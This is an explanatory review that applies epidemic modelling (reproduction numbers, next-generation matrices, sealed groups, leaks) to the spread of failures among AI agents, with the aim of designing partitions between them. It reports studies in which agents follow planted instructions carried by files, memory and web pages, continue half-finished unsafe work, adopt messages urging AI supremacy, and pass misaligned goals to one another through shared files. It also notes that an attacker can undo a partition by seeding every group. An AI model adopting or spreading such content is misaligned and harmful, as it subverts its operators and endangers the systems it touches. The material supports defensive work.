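# Separating AI agents into groups to limit the spread of failures: what epidemic theory, experiments and incidents show

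## What spreads between AI agents, and what a reproduction number counts

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, often with a memory that lasts between sessions. Companies run agents in teams, and agents that belong to different people come across one another's work in documents, code and public websites. Failures can therefore spread between agents, because ordinary work can carry a planted instruction, a false belief or a bad way of finishing a task from one agent to another.

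One safeguard, borrowed from quarantine, is a partition, which divides the agents into groups with no intended contact between them so that a failure in one group stays there. The usual measure of spread, the reproduction number, also comes from epidemiology. It is the number of others that one infected member of a population infects. It is easy to misread because a partition can shrink an outbreak without lowering its reproduction number, or slow the outbreak and change nothing else.

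### How one agent's output reaches another

An agent works in a loop. The model reads a text made up of its standing instructions (the system prompt), the task, the contents of its memory and the results so far. It picks an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result, and picks the next action. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles the text and carries out the actions. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, do not change during this loop. An infected agent is one that has taken up a harmful instruction, belief or strategy and can pass it on. Because its weights have not changed, it differs from a clean copy only in what it has read and stored. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that the same model can be clean in one session and infected in another running at the same time.

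Agents do not need a chat channel to be in contact. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, define a multi-agent system as a network whose members interact either directly or by changing an environment they share, and the second half of that definition covers a lot of ground. The routes are roughly these:

- Messages. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, gave six coding agents a tool for writing to each other privately while they worked through a common task list.
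- A shared memory store, which several agents read from and write to.
- Files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes the everyday version: Alice's assistant reads a report and later drafts a handoff document, which Bob's assistant then reads. The two assistants have private memories and no way of writing to each other.
- Tool outputs, when a search result, database record or test log contains something another agent wrote.
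- Public web pages, such as a wiki that one agent edits and another looks up.

A carrier is a file, memory store, tool output or web page that holds harmful content and can infect the agents that read it. Carriers make it hard to cut off all contact between agents. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports work by Das and colleagues in which some agents with misaligned goals passed those goals on through shared files while the dedicated memory interface was switched off.

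### Failures that travel and failures that only coincide

Much of the research concerns deliberate attacks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way an application combines untrusted input with instructions from someone more trusted. The injection is indirect when the attacker plants the text in a page or document that the model will later fetch. In a jailbreak, the system's own user tries to get past restrictions on the model's output. "Corrupted instruction" is a looser term for a standing order in a prompt, memory or file that the agent still follows even though it no longer matches what its owner intended. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can keep acting on a flawed premise in its memory long after the original source has disappeared.

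An outbreak can also start without an attacker. Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab begin with an agent that discovers a forbidden shortcut by itself during legitimate work. That agent is the seed, the first infected agent or file, which no other agent infected. If each decision independently has a probability p of producing a seed, then the probability that M decisions produce at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^M. If p is 1 in 10,000, the probability of at least one seed in 10,000 decisions is about 63%. Partitioning the agents does not change this probability, only what happens after a seed appears.

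The adoption probability is the chance that an agent exposed to harmful content acts on it rather than just reading it. Wu and colleagues measured something close to this in 20 scenarios, each run in a container with no outside network. On legitimate tasks, agents in four model configurations carried out a prohibited action 0–5% of the time. When the same configurations were given a half-finished piece of unsafe work and told only to continue, they carried out the prohibited action in 40–95% of cases. Direct requests for the same harmful act succeeded less often than this, by 5 to 45 percentage points. An agent that almost never comes up with a harmful strategy may therefore readily continue one. A model with weakened refusals wrote the half-finished work, so the exposure was probably stronger than most that agents meet by chance. The experiment also did not test whether the agents would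 pass the strategy on to others.

Those are transmitted failures, which pass from agent to agent. Engineers have long had a separate category, common-cause failures, for machines that break together without one breaking another. The ISO definition in *Common-Cause Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon of drilling-industry terms, covers failures of different items that share a direct cause, occur close together in time and are "not consequences of each other". The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also looks for a coupling mechanism, which is whatever exposes several components to the same cause. For agents, this is usually a shared model, prompt, update or data source. If a faulty update makes two hundred agents skip a safety check, cutting contact between them will not help, because the fault did not spread through that contact.

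On a dashboard, a failure that spreads from one agent to another can look identical to two agents failing separately. The failure spread if the second agent would not have failed without the first failing, but records often contain too little information to determine this. For example, Wu and colleagues could not tell from public accounts of the OpenAI incident of July 2026 whether the agents that gathered on one message board had shared its location with each other or found it separately.

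### Counting cases: R0 and R

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of others that one typical infected member of a population infects when nobody else has the infection yet. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) write in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that it depends mainly on how long a case stays contagious, how often it makes contact, and how likely each contact is to transmit. Suppose an infected agent's output reaches eight others before somebody clears the infection, and one in four adopts what it reads. R0 is then 8 × 1/4 = 2. One case leads to two new cases, those two lead to four, and the tenth round adds 1,024 if the population is large enough.

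If the operator closes half the channels, the output reaches four agents, and each case infects one other on average. Closing half of the remaining channels lowers the average to 0.5. A chain from one seed then dies out, with an expected total of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 cases, including the seed. The threshold is an average of 1, below which an infection dies out. Above it, the infection can grow but may still die out early by chance. For example, if the number of new cases per case varies randomly around 2 (a Poisson distribution), about one in five chains started by a single seed dies out.

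The effective reproduction number, R, is the same average under current conditions, with defences in place and some members already infected or immune. Delamater and colleagues argue that vaccination lowers R but not R0, because R0 by definition describes a population in which everyone is susceptible. Partitioning a population does change R0, because it alters who meets whom, and R0 depends on contact. Their examples of what affects R0 include whether a society is integrated or segregated. R0 therefore depends on more than the germ, and they cite a review that found feasible values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3. Likewise, a jailbreak has an R0 only within a particular deployment.

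*The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability* shows that an overall R of 1, which health agencies read as stability, can hide an early resurgence because it averages over groups that differ. Calculating R for a population made of groups requires a next-generation matrix, which is a table of who infects whom.

### Reproduction number, speed and size

R doesn't measure how fast an epidemic grows. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call R the strength of an epidemic and its exponential growth rate, r, the speed. The generation interval T, the time between an infection and the next one it causes, links the two. If all intervals have the same length, R0 = e^(rT) and cases double every ln 2 / r. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* gives these formulas for two viruses in the Netherlands. Two fleets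 of agents could both have R0 = 2 but spread content at different speeds. If an agent in the first fleet passes content on after an hour, ten doublings take ten hours. If people carry files between agents by hand in the second fleet and each step takes a week, ten doublings take ten weeks.

The delay helps only if someone uses it to remove infected agents. Dushoff and Park show that removing cases at a steady rate stops an epidemic once that rate exceeds the epidemic's growth rate, r. With R0 = 2 and equal intervals between infections, this means catching more than half of the infected agents before they transmit. The first operator has an hour to do this, and the second has a week.

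Outbreak size is the share of the population infected by the end. R0 describes the start of an outbreak, but *Why the Spectral Radius?* explains that it influences the whole course, including the final size. When everybody mixes evenly and nobody is infected twice, the share z infected in a large outbreak solves z = 1 − e^(−R0·z), which gives about 80% for R0 = 2 and 58% for R0 = 1.5. *The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control* also states the condition of even mixing, which a partition is meant to break. If 100 agents are split into ten sealed groups of ten, and each infected agent still reaches eight others, all now in its own group, the first case still infects two on average. But an outbreak that starts with one agent can then reach at most ten, compared with about eighty for a large outbreak in the undivided population.

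### What a partition can separate

The most obvious way to separate groups of agents is to restrict which agents can message each other. Splitting memory, files and tools goes further, because one group should then never read what another has written. The operator can also run the groups on different underlying models. Each of these measures can be used without the others. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had private memories and could not message each other, but content still passed between them in documents. The six coding agents of Papadopoulos and colleagues shared a workspace, so removing their message tool would still have left files as a route between them.

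Giving each group of agents a different model doesn't reduce contact between the groups, but it can still stop a failure from spreading between them, because models differ in what they adopt. In the coding team, agents running DeepSeek V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash adopted a message urging AI supremacy, while those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Dividing agents by model is also the only one of these partitions that addresses a fault in the model itself. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, sort the security literature by five boundaries, those between the agent and its user, its tools, its real-world actions, other agents and the outside environment. None of these divides agents by model, so a system could enforce all five and a fault in a shared model could still make every agent fail at once.

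Whether separation works therefore depends on which quantity it is meant to reduce (reproduction number, outbreak size or speed), what is partitioned (messages; memory, files and tools; or models), and whether the failure is transmitted or common-cause. Some combinations cannot work, such as partitioning messages to stop a bad update. Others depend on what happens to the contacts that used to run between groups. Those contacts are removed if they disappear, and redirected if agents replace them with contacts inside their own group.

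### Where agents differ from people

Epidemiologists built these tools for people and animals, and agents differ from both in ways that affect the numbers. One difference is that agents can copy a message word for word, so it can be as potent at the tenth hop as at the first, whereas a rumour decays as people retell it. Agents do not always copy exactly, though. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran chains of up to ten hops and wiped each agent's working context between sessions, so that only its files survived. When agents paraphrased the content, it drifted. In one case, a message about American dominance became a note about depending on x86 and Linux. Drifted content could still spread just as well, and a defence that searches for known text could miss it.

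A carrier such as a poisoned document also keeps exposing new readers after the operator has shut down the agent that wrote it. The nearest equivalent in human disease is a contaminated well. Wu and colleagues note that stored objects can connect runs that never overlap in time. Running two groups on different days therefore does not separate them if they use the same folder.

An operator can clear an infected agent by wiping its context and memory, but the agent is then as susceptible as it was before. *AgentWorm* (2026) therefore models agents as moving from susceptible to infected and back again, with no immune stage, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* notes that a memory reset does not end an outbreak while infected files still circulate. Because agents can be reinfected, the size formula above no longer holds. An outbreak may never end and instead settle at a level where new infections balance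 resets. Immunity has to come from something other than a reset. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost totally immune.

AI agents can also be more alike than people are. People vary in susceptibility, so an infection stops spreading along some paths when it reaches someone resistant. Thousands of agents can share one model and one prompt, so content that infects one of them will probably infect most of them. A single cause can also make them all fail, even if nothing spreads between them.

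Epidemiologists have to estimate people's contacts, which depend on how they live, whereas a designer can configure the number of channels between agents to be eight, four or none. Some channels are set by software defaults without the designer noticing. Wu and colleagues found that two containers for nominally separate evaluation runs could exchange data because the evaluation software had put both on the same default network.

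## Theory: when complete separation lowers the reproduction number and when it raises it

When all agents are alike and any of them can meet any other, R0 is the number of contacts multiplied by the adoption probability. This formula fails for a divided population, because an infected agent in a busy group causes more cases than one in a quiet group, and causes them in different groups. *Mathematical epidemiology* describes how to count the new cases in each group separately. These counts form the next-generation matrix, K. Its entry in row i and column j is the number of cases in group i that one infected member of group j causes.

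### From a table of cases to R0

Suppose a company runs research agents and coding agents, and an agent of either kind adopts the harmful content it reads with probability 1/4. Before anyone clears it, an infected research agent's output reaches four other research agents and two coding agents. An infected coding agent's output reaches two research agents and seven other coding agents. K is then:

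| | One infected research agent | One infected coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| New cases among research agents | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 |
| New cases among coding agents | 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 | 7 × 1/4 = 1.75 |

A research agent infects 1.5 others in total and a coding agent 2.25, so R0 should lie between these values. We can find it by applying the table repeatedly, once for each round of infection. If the first infected agent is a research agent, it leads on average to 1.5 cases in the first round, then 2.63, 4.97 and 9.73. The number of cases grows by a factor of 1.5, then 1.75, 1.89 and 1.96. If the first infected agent is a coding agent, the factors start at 2.25 and fall to 2.08 and 2.03. Both sequences of factors approach 2, which is R0.

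They do so because the mix of cases settles into fixed proportions. If one research agent and two coding agents are infected, the next round has 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 infected research agents and 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.75 = 4 infected coding agents, twice as many of each. A mix that K only rescales is an eigenvector of K, and the scaling factor, here 2, is its eigenvalue. This K also has a smaller eigenvalue, 0.75, whose contribution fades after a few rounds. The largest absolute value among the eigenvalues is the spectral radius, which equals R0.

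*On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0* (Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz, 1990) made this the definition of R0 for populations whose members differ. It defines the number of cases that a "typical" infected individual causes as the dominant eigenvalue of an operator, which is the matrix K when the number of groups is finite. A typical individual is one drawn from the settled mix. In the example, a third of the cases are research agents and two thirds are coding agents, so a typical case causes an average of 1/3 × 1.5 + 2/3 × 2.25 = 2 new cases.

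The threshold is still 1 under the new definition. In *Reproduction numbers and sub-threshold endemic equilibria for compartmental models of disease transmission*, van den Driessche and Watmough proved for a broad class of models that the disease-free state is locally stable if R0 is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. "Locally stable" means that the disease dies out after a sufficiently small introduction. In some models, a large introduction can make the disease persist even though R0 is below 1.

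For two groups there is a formula, which *Modeling optimal treatment strategies in a heterogeneous mixing model* gives in terms of each group's activity and the shares of contacts within and between groups. In the notation of K, it is

R0 = ½ [K11 + K22 + √((K11 − K22)² + 4·K12·K21)].

K11 and K22 are the numbers of cases that each group causes in itself, and K12 and K21 are the numbers that each group causes in the other. With the values in the table, the reproduction number is ½ (2.75 + 1.25) = 2.

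### Separate groups have the R0 of the worst one

If research and coding agents never interact, K12 and K21 are zero and only the diagonal entries, K11 and K22, remain. (If the groups have subgroups, the matrix is called "block-diagonal" because whole blocks remain along the diagonal.) The square root reduces to the difference between K11 and K22, so R0 is the larger of the two, here 1.75.

Averaging the groups' reproduction numbers can be badly misleading. Suppose an operator has ten separate groups, nine with a reproduction number of 0.5 and one with a reproduction number of 2. The average is 0.65, which looks safe, but R0 for the whole system is 2, the largest of the ten, and an outbreak that starts in the tenth group can grow. R0 is also the wrong forecast for an outbreak that starts in any of the other nine groups, where the expected total is two cases, including the first.

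A single R0 therefore describes a separated population less well than a connected one. Bouros, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations*, found that the same is true of a single growth rate. When groups interact, cases in all of them eventually grow at one common rate, even if the groups differ in how long an infected member takes to infect another. Without any contact between groups, each group's outbreak generally grows at its own rate. Bouros and colleagues doubt that any public health policy would isolate parts of a population so completely, and any contact between the groups, however rare, restores the common rate in the long run. Complete isolation is easier to specify for software than for people, although leaks can undo it.

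Contact between groups adds to R0 only if the infection can return to the group it came from. The formula contains the cross-group entries only as a product, so if either one is zero, R0 equals the larger of the two groups' own values. For example, reviewing agents might read the research agents' reports but never write anything that a research agent reads. Cutting this channel protects the reviewers from infection by the research group but leaves R0 unchanged.

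### When the lost contacts disappear

If a partition removes contacts between groups and nothing replaces them, it can lower R0 but cannot raise it. For example, if an infected agent causes 0.75 cases in each of four equal groups, including its own, every entry of K is 0.75, every column adds up to 3, and R0 is 3. After the operator cuts all contact between groups, the agent causes only the 0.75 cases in its own group, and R0 falls to 0.75, below the epidemic threshold of 1.

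The general rule, from Perron–Frobenius theory, is that lowering entries of a matrix cannot raise its spectral radius as long as no entry is negative. If two outbreaks start from the same seed, one with K and the other with a matrix whose entries are all the same or smaller, the second never has more expected cases in any group or round, so it cannot grow faster in the long run. Delmas, Dronnier and Zitt (2023), in *Optimal vaccination*, use the rule to show that vaccinating more people never raises the effective reproduction number.

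How far complete separation lowers R0 depends on what share of contact was between groups beforehand. If the population mixed evenly, splitting it into m equal groups divides R0 by m, so a population with R0 = 3 needs more than three groups to bring R0 below the threshold of 1. If most contact was already within groups, separation lowers R0 only slightly. For example, if each infected agent in either of two groups causes 2 cases in its own group and 0.1 in the other, R0 is 2.1, and complete separation lowers it to 2.

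The effect of separation also depends on the sizes of the groups. Delmas and colleagues study a family of matrices in which each entry is proportional to the size of a group, and entries between different groups are multiplied by 1 + ε. At ε = 0, everyone mixes evenly. At ε = −1, there is no contact between groups, no added contact within groups replaces it, and R0 is proportional to the size of the largest group. Splitting the population with R0 = 3 into four equal groups in this way lowers R0 to 0.75. But if one group holds 40% of the agents and the other three hold 20% each, R0 is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1.

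This also changes where defences help most. Suppose the operator of those four unequal groups can make some agents immune, for instance with a system-prompt warning like the one that worked in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments. Immunising every agent in the three smaller groups, 60% of the population, leaves R0 at 1.2, but immunising one sixth of the largest group, less than 7% of the population, lowers it to 1. Delmas and colleagues prove more generally that, in their family of matrices, the best way to allocate a vaccine when members prefer their own group is the worst way when members prefer other groups.

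### When agents replace the lost contacts

Agents usually contact each other because a task requires it, and the task still has to be done after the operator separates them into groups. If an orchestrator, the program that hands out subtasks, used to pick any free agent and now picks any free agent in the same group, each agent has as many contacts as before, but all of them are within its group.

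In the four equal groups, an infected agent then causes all 3 of its cases within its own group. K has 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so R0 is still 3. The result holds whenever all the columns of K have the same sum, because every infected agent then causes the same number of cases, wherever they occur. The partition can still make the outbreak smaller, as with the ten sealed groups of ten agents.

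Partial replacement is probably more common than either extreme. If agents replace a share f of their lost contacts with contacts inside the group, R0 in the four-group example is 0.75 + 2.25f. An operator who counts on the drop from 3 to 0.75 therefore loses the protection of an R0 below 1 if agents replace more than one ninth (about 11%) of their lost contacts.

*The Effect of Assortativity on Mpox Spreading with Two Core Groups* (Nedényi, Benke and Röst, 2025) compared removing contacts with redirecting them. It simulated mpox among 10,000 people, 500 of whom belonged to two "core groups" with more sexual contacts than the rest. The simulation began with ten infected people in one core group. The restriction cut sexual contact between the core groups by up to 100%, and the people affected either lost those contacts or replaced them within their own group.

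Nedényi and colleagues report an R0 of about 2.8 for core groups that divide their contacts in the same way, whatever that division is. Redirecting all cross-group contacts into the groups therefore leaves R0 unchanged. Deleting those contacts from the paper's matrix instead lowers R0 to about 1.5 if half of the core groups' sexual contacts were cross-group, and to about 2.3 if a fifth were.

Outbreak sizes in the simulations followed the same pattern. Over 1,000 runs per setting, removing contacts made outbreaks smaller, and redirecting them mostly had no effect. When one core group lost its contacts and the other replaced them, outbreak size depended most on the behaviour of the group where the infection started. In one setting, however, redirecting contacts made an outbreak larger. This setting had 400 people in one core group and 100 in the other, and members of both groups had 80% of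 their sexual contacts with members of the larger one. When members of the smaller group replaced their lost contacts with contacts among themselves, the outbreak in that group became considerably larger than with no restriction, although R0 hardly changed.

### When busy agents end up together

So far, redirecting contacts has left R0 unchanged, but only because the groups were alike. Suppose 20% of agents are busy and make 5 contacts each while infected, the other 80% are quiet and make 1, and each contact infects with probability 0.3. A busy agent infects 1.5 others on average and a quiet one 0.3, with or without a partition.

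In the first case, the agents mix in proportion to their activity. In a population of 100, the 20 busy agents make 100 contacts and the 80 quiet ones make 80, so a random contact leads to a busy agent with probability 100/180, or 56%. Once the mix of infected agents settles, 56% of them are therefore busy and 44% are quiet. R0 is 0.56 × 1.5 + 0.44 × 0.3 = 0.97, which is below 1, so outbreaks die out. Multiplying the infection probability by the mean of the squared contact numbers and dividing by the mean contact number gives the same result, 0.3 × 5.8/1.8 = 0.97.

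Suppose the busy agents are now separated from the quiet ones, and every agent keeps the same number of contacts. A busy agent still infects 1.5 others, but all of them are now busy agents who do the same. R0 is 1.5 in the busy group and 0.3 in the quiet one, so R0 for the whole population rises from 0.97 to 1.5. The separation alone has made an outbreak possible, because most chains of infection that reached quiet agents used to end there. If the agents had instead lost the contacts across groups without replacing them, R0 would have fallen to 0.83.

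Partial separation is enough for this. If each agent reserves some share of its contacts for its own group and spreads the rest in proportion to activity, R0 reaches 1 when the reserved share is about 9%, and 1.2 when it is 50%.

In *Metapopulation epidemic models with heterogeneous mixing and travel behaviour*, Apolloni, Poletto and colleagues (2014) build K this way for two groups of people, from the groups' sizes, their activity and the fraction of contacts that cross between them. They also require the total number of contacts to be the same in each direction, so if children meet adults a thousand times, adults meet children a thousand times. The busy and quiet agents meet this condition, with about 44 contacts in each direction. Real agents may not, since thousands of agents can read a page whose author reads nothing of theirs. In *Diffusion and Contagion in Networks with Heterogeneous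 Agents and Homophily*, Jackson and López-Pintado (2011) allow for such one-sided attention in their model of how behaviours and diseases spread, and reach much the same conclusions.

### When vulnerable agents end up together

Differences in adoption probability have the same effect as differences in activity, so dividing agents by their underlying model can raise the reproduction number. In the coding team of Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents on some models adopted a message that agents on other models ignored. Suppose half of a fleet runs on a model with an adoption probability of 0.4, the other half runs on a model with 0.05, and every infected agent reaches four others. If the two halves mix evenly, an infected agent causes an average of 4 × ½ × 0.4 + 4 × ½ × 0.05 = 0.9 new cases. If the operator groups the agents by model and redirects their contacts to their own group, the vulnerable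 half has an R0 of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The resistant agents are safer, but they no longer absorb half of the vulnerable agents' contacts.

Jackson and López-Pintado model two types of members who differ in this way. They hold the number of meetings fixed and vary homophily, the tendency to meet one's own type. An infection that spreads within each type in isolation also spreads when the types mix, and one that spreads within neither type still doesn't spread when they mix. If it spreads within only one type in isolation, it spreads through the whole population once homophily is high enough.

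The result that two individually safe types stay safe when connected assumes that connecting them adds no contacts. The four groups with own values of 0.75 are each safe in isolation, but joining them gives an R0 of 3 because each agent then has four times as many contacts. Someone who starts from the homophily literature and someone who starts from quarantine can therefore disagree about whether separation helps, even if both have their mathematics right. The first assumes that separation redirects contacts into an agent's own group, while the second assumes that it removes them.

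Izquierdo, Izquierdo and López-Pintado (2018), in *Mixing and diffusion in a two-type population*, give the exact level of mixing that ends an infection. Their model has two groups of equal size in which members recover and become susceptible again, as agents do after a reset. Call the groups' own reproduction numbers λ1 and λ2, where λ2 is above 1 and the product λ1λ2 is below 1. The infection dies out once the share of contacts that cross between the groups exceeds

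1 − (1 − λ1λ2)/(λ1 + λ2 − 2λ1λ2).

With λ1 = 0.25 and λ2 = 2, the threshold is 60% of contacts crossing between groups. If two equal groups mix evenly, 50% of contacts cross and R0 is 1.13, so stopping the spread in this case requires deliberately making contacts between groups more common than contacts within them. For an operator, this would mean pairing each vulnerable agent mostly with resistant ones.

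Complete separation can protect one group even when it raises R0. In the same example, it leaves half of the vulnerable group infected at any time and none of the resistant group. A little mixing brings infection into the resistant group. As mixing increases further, infection in that group peaks and then falls, so additional contact can benefit both groups. An operator who cares only about the resistant group, perhaps because those agents control something important, may reasonably choose complete separation and accept the higher R0 in the vulnerable group.

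### The theorem behind these cases

These results are instances of a theorem that the mathematician Samuel Karlin published in 1982. *Karlin Theory On Growth and Mixing Extended to Linear Differential Equations* (2010) puts it in words: when things grow or decay at different rates in different sites, more mixing between the sites means a lower long-term growth rate for the whole. For infections, write K as

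K = [(1 − α)I + αP]D.

D is a diagonal matrix of the groups' reproduction numbers under complete separation. Each column of P shows how members of one group would divide their contacts among all the groups if they mixed. The identity matrix I represents contact only within one's own group. The number α runs from 0 (complete separation) to 1 (mixing according to P). The total number of contacts stays the same as α changes.

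The spectral radius of K never rises as α increases. *Resolvent Positive Linear Operators Exhibit the Reduction Phenomenon* (2011) shows that it strictly falls when the groups' own values are not all equal and P connects every group to every other, directly or through other groups. Complete separation with redirected contacts therefore produces the highest R0 possible for a given D and P. At best, separation leaves R0 unchanged, which happens when the groups are identical.

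Under the same conditions the curve is strictly convex, so the last steps towards complete separation raise R0 the most. For the busy and quiet agents, R0 rises by 0.23 as the share of contacts reserved for an agent's own group goes from none to half, and by another 0.30 as it goes from half to all.

In the cases so far, members stayed in their groups and had contact across a boundary, but infected individuals can also move between groups. The nearest equivalent for agents is an operator reassigning an agent to another workspace without clearing its memory. *Fast Diffusion Inhibits Disease Outbreaks* (Gao and Dong, 2019) models a disease in several patches, such as towns, each with its own transmission and recovery rates. The number of people an infected person is expected to infect depends on how long that person spends infected in each patch and how fast the infection passes on there. The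 paper proves that each increase in the rate at which infected people move between patches lowers R0, unless all the patches have the same reproduction number, in which case movement has no effect. This settled a 2007 conjecture and extended it to movement that is more frequent in one direction than in the other.

When no agents move between workspaces, the overall R0 equals that of the worst workspace. As movement increases, it approaches a weighted average of the workspaces' separate R0 values. For two workspaces with separate values of 1.5 and 0.3, the same clearing rate and equal movement in each direction, the overall R0 falls from 1.5 towards 0.9. It drops below 1 once infected agents change workspace more than 1.75 times as often as operators clear them. Below that rate, the infection can persist because agents move too little.

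R0 measures whether an infection can invade the population as a whole, but a moving infected agent also carries the infection to places that had none, so the result above is not a reason to move infected agents around. The models also differ on what else restricting movement achieves. *Analysis of a Reaction-Diffusion Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Epidemic Patch Model* (2023) includes movement within regions as well as between them. In its simulations, limiting the local movement of susceptible people no longer eliminates the disease once people can travel between regions.

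### What measured contacts add

The worked examples use invented numbers, so they don't show whether real populations are uneven enough for this to matter. *Generalized contact matrices for epidemic modeling* (Manna, Dall'Amico and colleagues, 2023) starts from a survey of who meets whom in eight age groups in Hungary. The spectral radius of that contact matrix is 35.74. The paper then divides each age group into three invented classes, with 35%, 45% and 20% of the population, and keeps the total number of contacts the same.

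When the classes mixed at random, the spectral radius stayed at 35.74. In another version, members of the three classes had 60%, 50% and 65% of their contacts within their own class, which epidemiologists call assortative mixing. The smallest class also made 40% of all contacts. The spectral radius rose by about 47%, to 52.5, and R0 for any given disease rises in the same proportion.

Part of that increase comes from unequal activity, which Manna and colleagues introduced together with assortative mixing. The calculation used for the busy and quiet agents suggests that unequal activity alone, with mixing in proportion to it, would raise R0 by about 27%. The preference for one's own class accounts for the rest. They also prove that adding a further division to a contact matrix can never lower the calculated R0, so an estimate from average contact numbers is too low whenever it ignores a division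 that matters. With wealth data from a survey of 1,000 Hungarian adults in June 2022, adding the division again raised the spectral radius, but by much less than with the invented classes. Mixing by wealth in that survey was clearly assortative, so a strong preference for one's own group does not by itself imply a large effect.

The age data in Bouros and colleagues' simulations can be used to test complete separation. Their matrix, adapted from a published survey, gives average daily contacts between people aged 0–20, 20–65 and over 65. People aged 20–65 have 12.57 contacts a day, 7.41 of them with their own age group. The spectral radius of the whole matrix is 9.72. It would fall to 7.41 if the three age groups stopped meeting and nobody replaced the lost contacts, but rise to 12.57 if everybody replaced them within their own age group.

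Bouros and colleagues ran some of their simulations at a reproduction number of 1.2. From that value, complete separation of the age groups either lowers the number to 0.91, and the epidemic declines, or raises it to 1.55, and the epidemic grows faster. Which happens depends entirely on what people do with the time they used to spend with other age groups.

### When "segregation lowers R" is true

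After complete separation, R0 is the largest of the groups' own values, so separation lowers R0 if and only if every group's value after the partition is below the whole population's R0 before it. Removing all contact between groups cannot raise R0, though it may leave R0 unchanged if the contacts ran in only one direction. Redirecting all of that contact into each agent's own group cannot lower R0 as long as each agent keeps its number of contacts and its adoption probability.

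Between these extremes there is a break-even point, which is the share of lost contacts that agents can replace within their group before R0 is back at its old value:

| Population | R0 before the partition | All lost contacts removed | All lost contacts redirected | Break-even share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal groups | 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 100% |
| Busy and quiet agents | 0.97 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 20% |
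| Two models, one more vulnerable | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 12.5% |
| Three age groups, from Bouros and colleagues | 1.2 | 0.91 | 1.55 | 45% |

The break-even share is lowest when the groups differ most in vulnerability or activity. Operators are also likely to find such divisions natural, for example by model, role or workload. A random division into groups of equal size has the highest break-even share, because each group gets a similar proportion of quiet and resistant agents.

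An operator can check the condition without knowing the whole matrix. They need to estimate R0 before the partition, then measure how many contacts agents in the most active or most vulnerable group still make afterwards, and how often the agents they reach adopt what they read. These measurements have to come from the running system, because the partition plan lists the channels the operator closed but gives little information about which remaining channels agents will use more.

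## Theory: leaks between groups, group size and the size of an outbreak

When R0 stays the same, how much a partition shrinks an outbreak depends on the number of seeds, the size of the groups and any leaks (paths that remain open between groups).

### Sealed groups and the number of seeds

If R0 is 3, the size equation z = 1 − e^(−3z) gives z = 0.94, so a large outbreak infects about 94% of a well-mixed population. If the population is split into four equal sealed groups and agents redirect all their lost contacts to their own group, R0 is still 3. But a large outbreak that starts with one infected agent then infects about 94% of one group, which is about 24% of the population.

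Most of that benefit depends on there being only one seed. If four seeds land in random groups, any particular group escapes all four with probability (3/4)^4, or 32%. On average the seeds hit 68% of the groups, and about 64% of all agents end up infected. For s seeds and m groups, the average share is 0.94 × [1 − (1 − 1/m)^s], as long as every seed starts a large outbreak:

| Average share of agents infected | 1 seed | 4 seeds | 20 seeds |
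|---|---|---|---|
| No partition | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 4 sealed groups | 24% | 64% | 94% |
| 20 sealed groups | 5% | 17% | 60% |
| 100 sealed groups | 1% | 4% | 17% |

The number of groups therefore has to be well above the number of seeds. An attacker who can choose where seeds land needs only one per group to undo the partition. A poisoned template that the operator copies into every group has the same effect.

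Some seeds die out by chance. *The dynamics of disease in a metapopulation* gives the probability that an infection takes hold in the simplest models as 1 − (1/R0)^I, where I is the number of individuals infected at the start. With R0 = 3, an infection takes hold two times in three from one seed and 99% of the time from four. Early extinction reduces the expected share infected more in a divided population, because the infection has to take hold separately in each group. With four random seeds, it lowers that share from 64% to 49% with four sealed groups, but only from 94% to 93% in an undivided population.

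### Counting infected groups

Suppose each infected agent infects 3 others in its own group and, through some leak, an average of 0.01 agents elsewhere. The leak barely changes R0, raising it from 3 to 3.01, but it may determine whether the outbreak stays in one group or reaches most of them. That depends on the group-to-group reproduction number, R*, which is the average number of other groups in which one infected group starts a large outbreak. The outbreak stops after a few groups if R* is below 1 but can keep spreading if R* is above 1.

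*Epidemics with Two Levels of Mixing* (Ball, Mollison and Scalia-Tomba, 1997) makes this idea precise with a model in which each infected individual has frequent contacts inside its group and rare ones with the population at large. R* is the mean size of an outbreak that spreads only inside a group, multiplied by the average number of infections that each case causes outside the group. The mean includes outbreaks that die out early, so it already accounts for the chance that an infection introduced into a group fails to spread.

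R* therefore depends heavily on how failures spread within groups. If each case infects 0.9 others in its group, local outbreaks average 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 cases however large the group is, and a leak of 0.01 gives an R* of 0.1. If each case infects more than one other in its group, the mean local outbreak grows in proportion to group size. Ball and colleagues prove that any leak rate above zero then allows a population-wide epidemic if the groups are big enough. In their example, groups have 1,000 members and each case infects about three others in its group and one elsewhere, which gives an R0 of about 4 and an R* of about 900.

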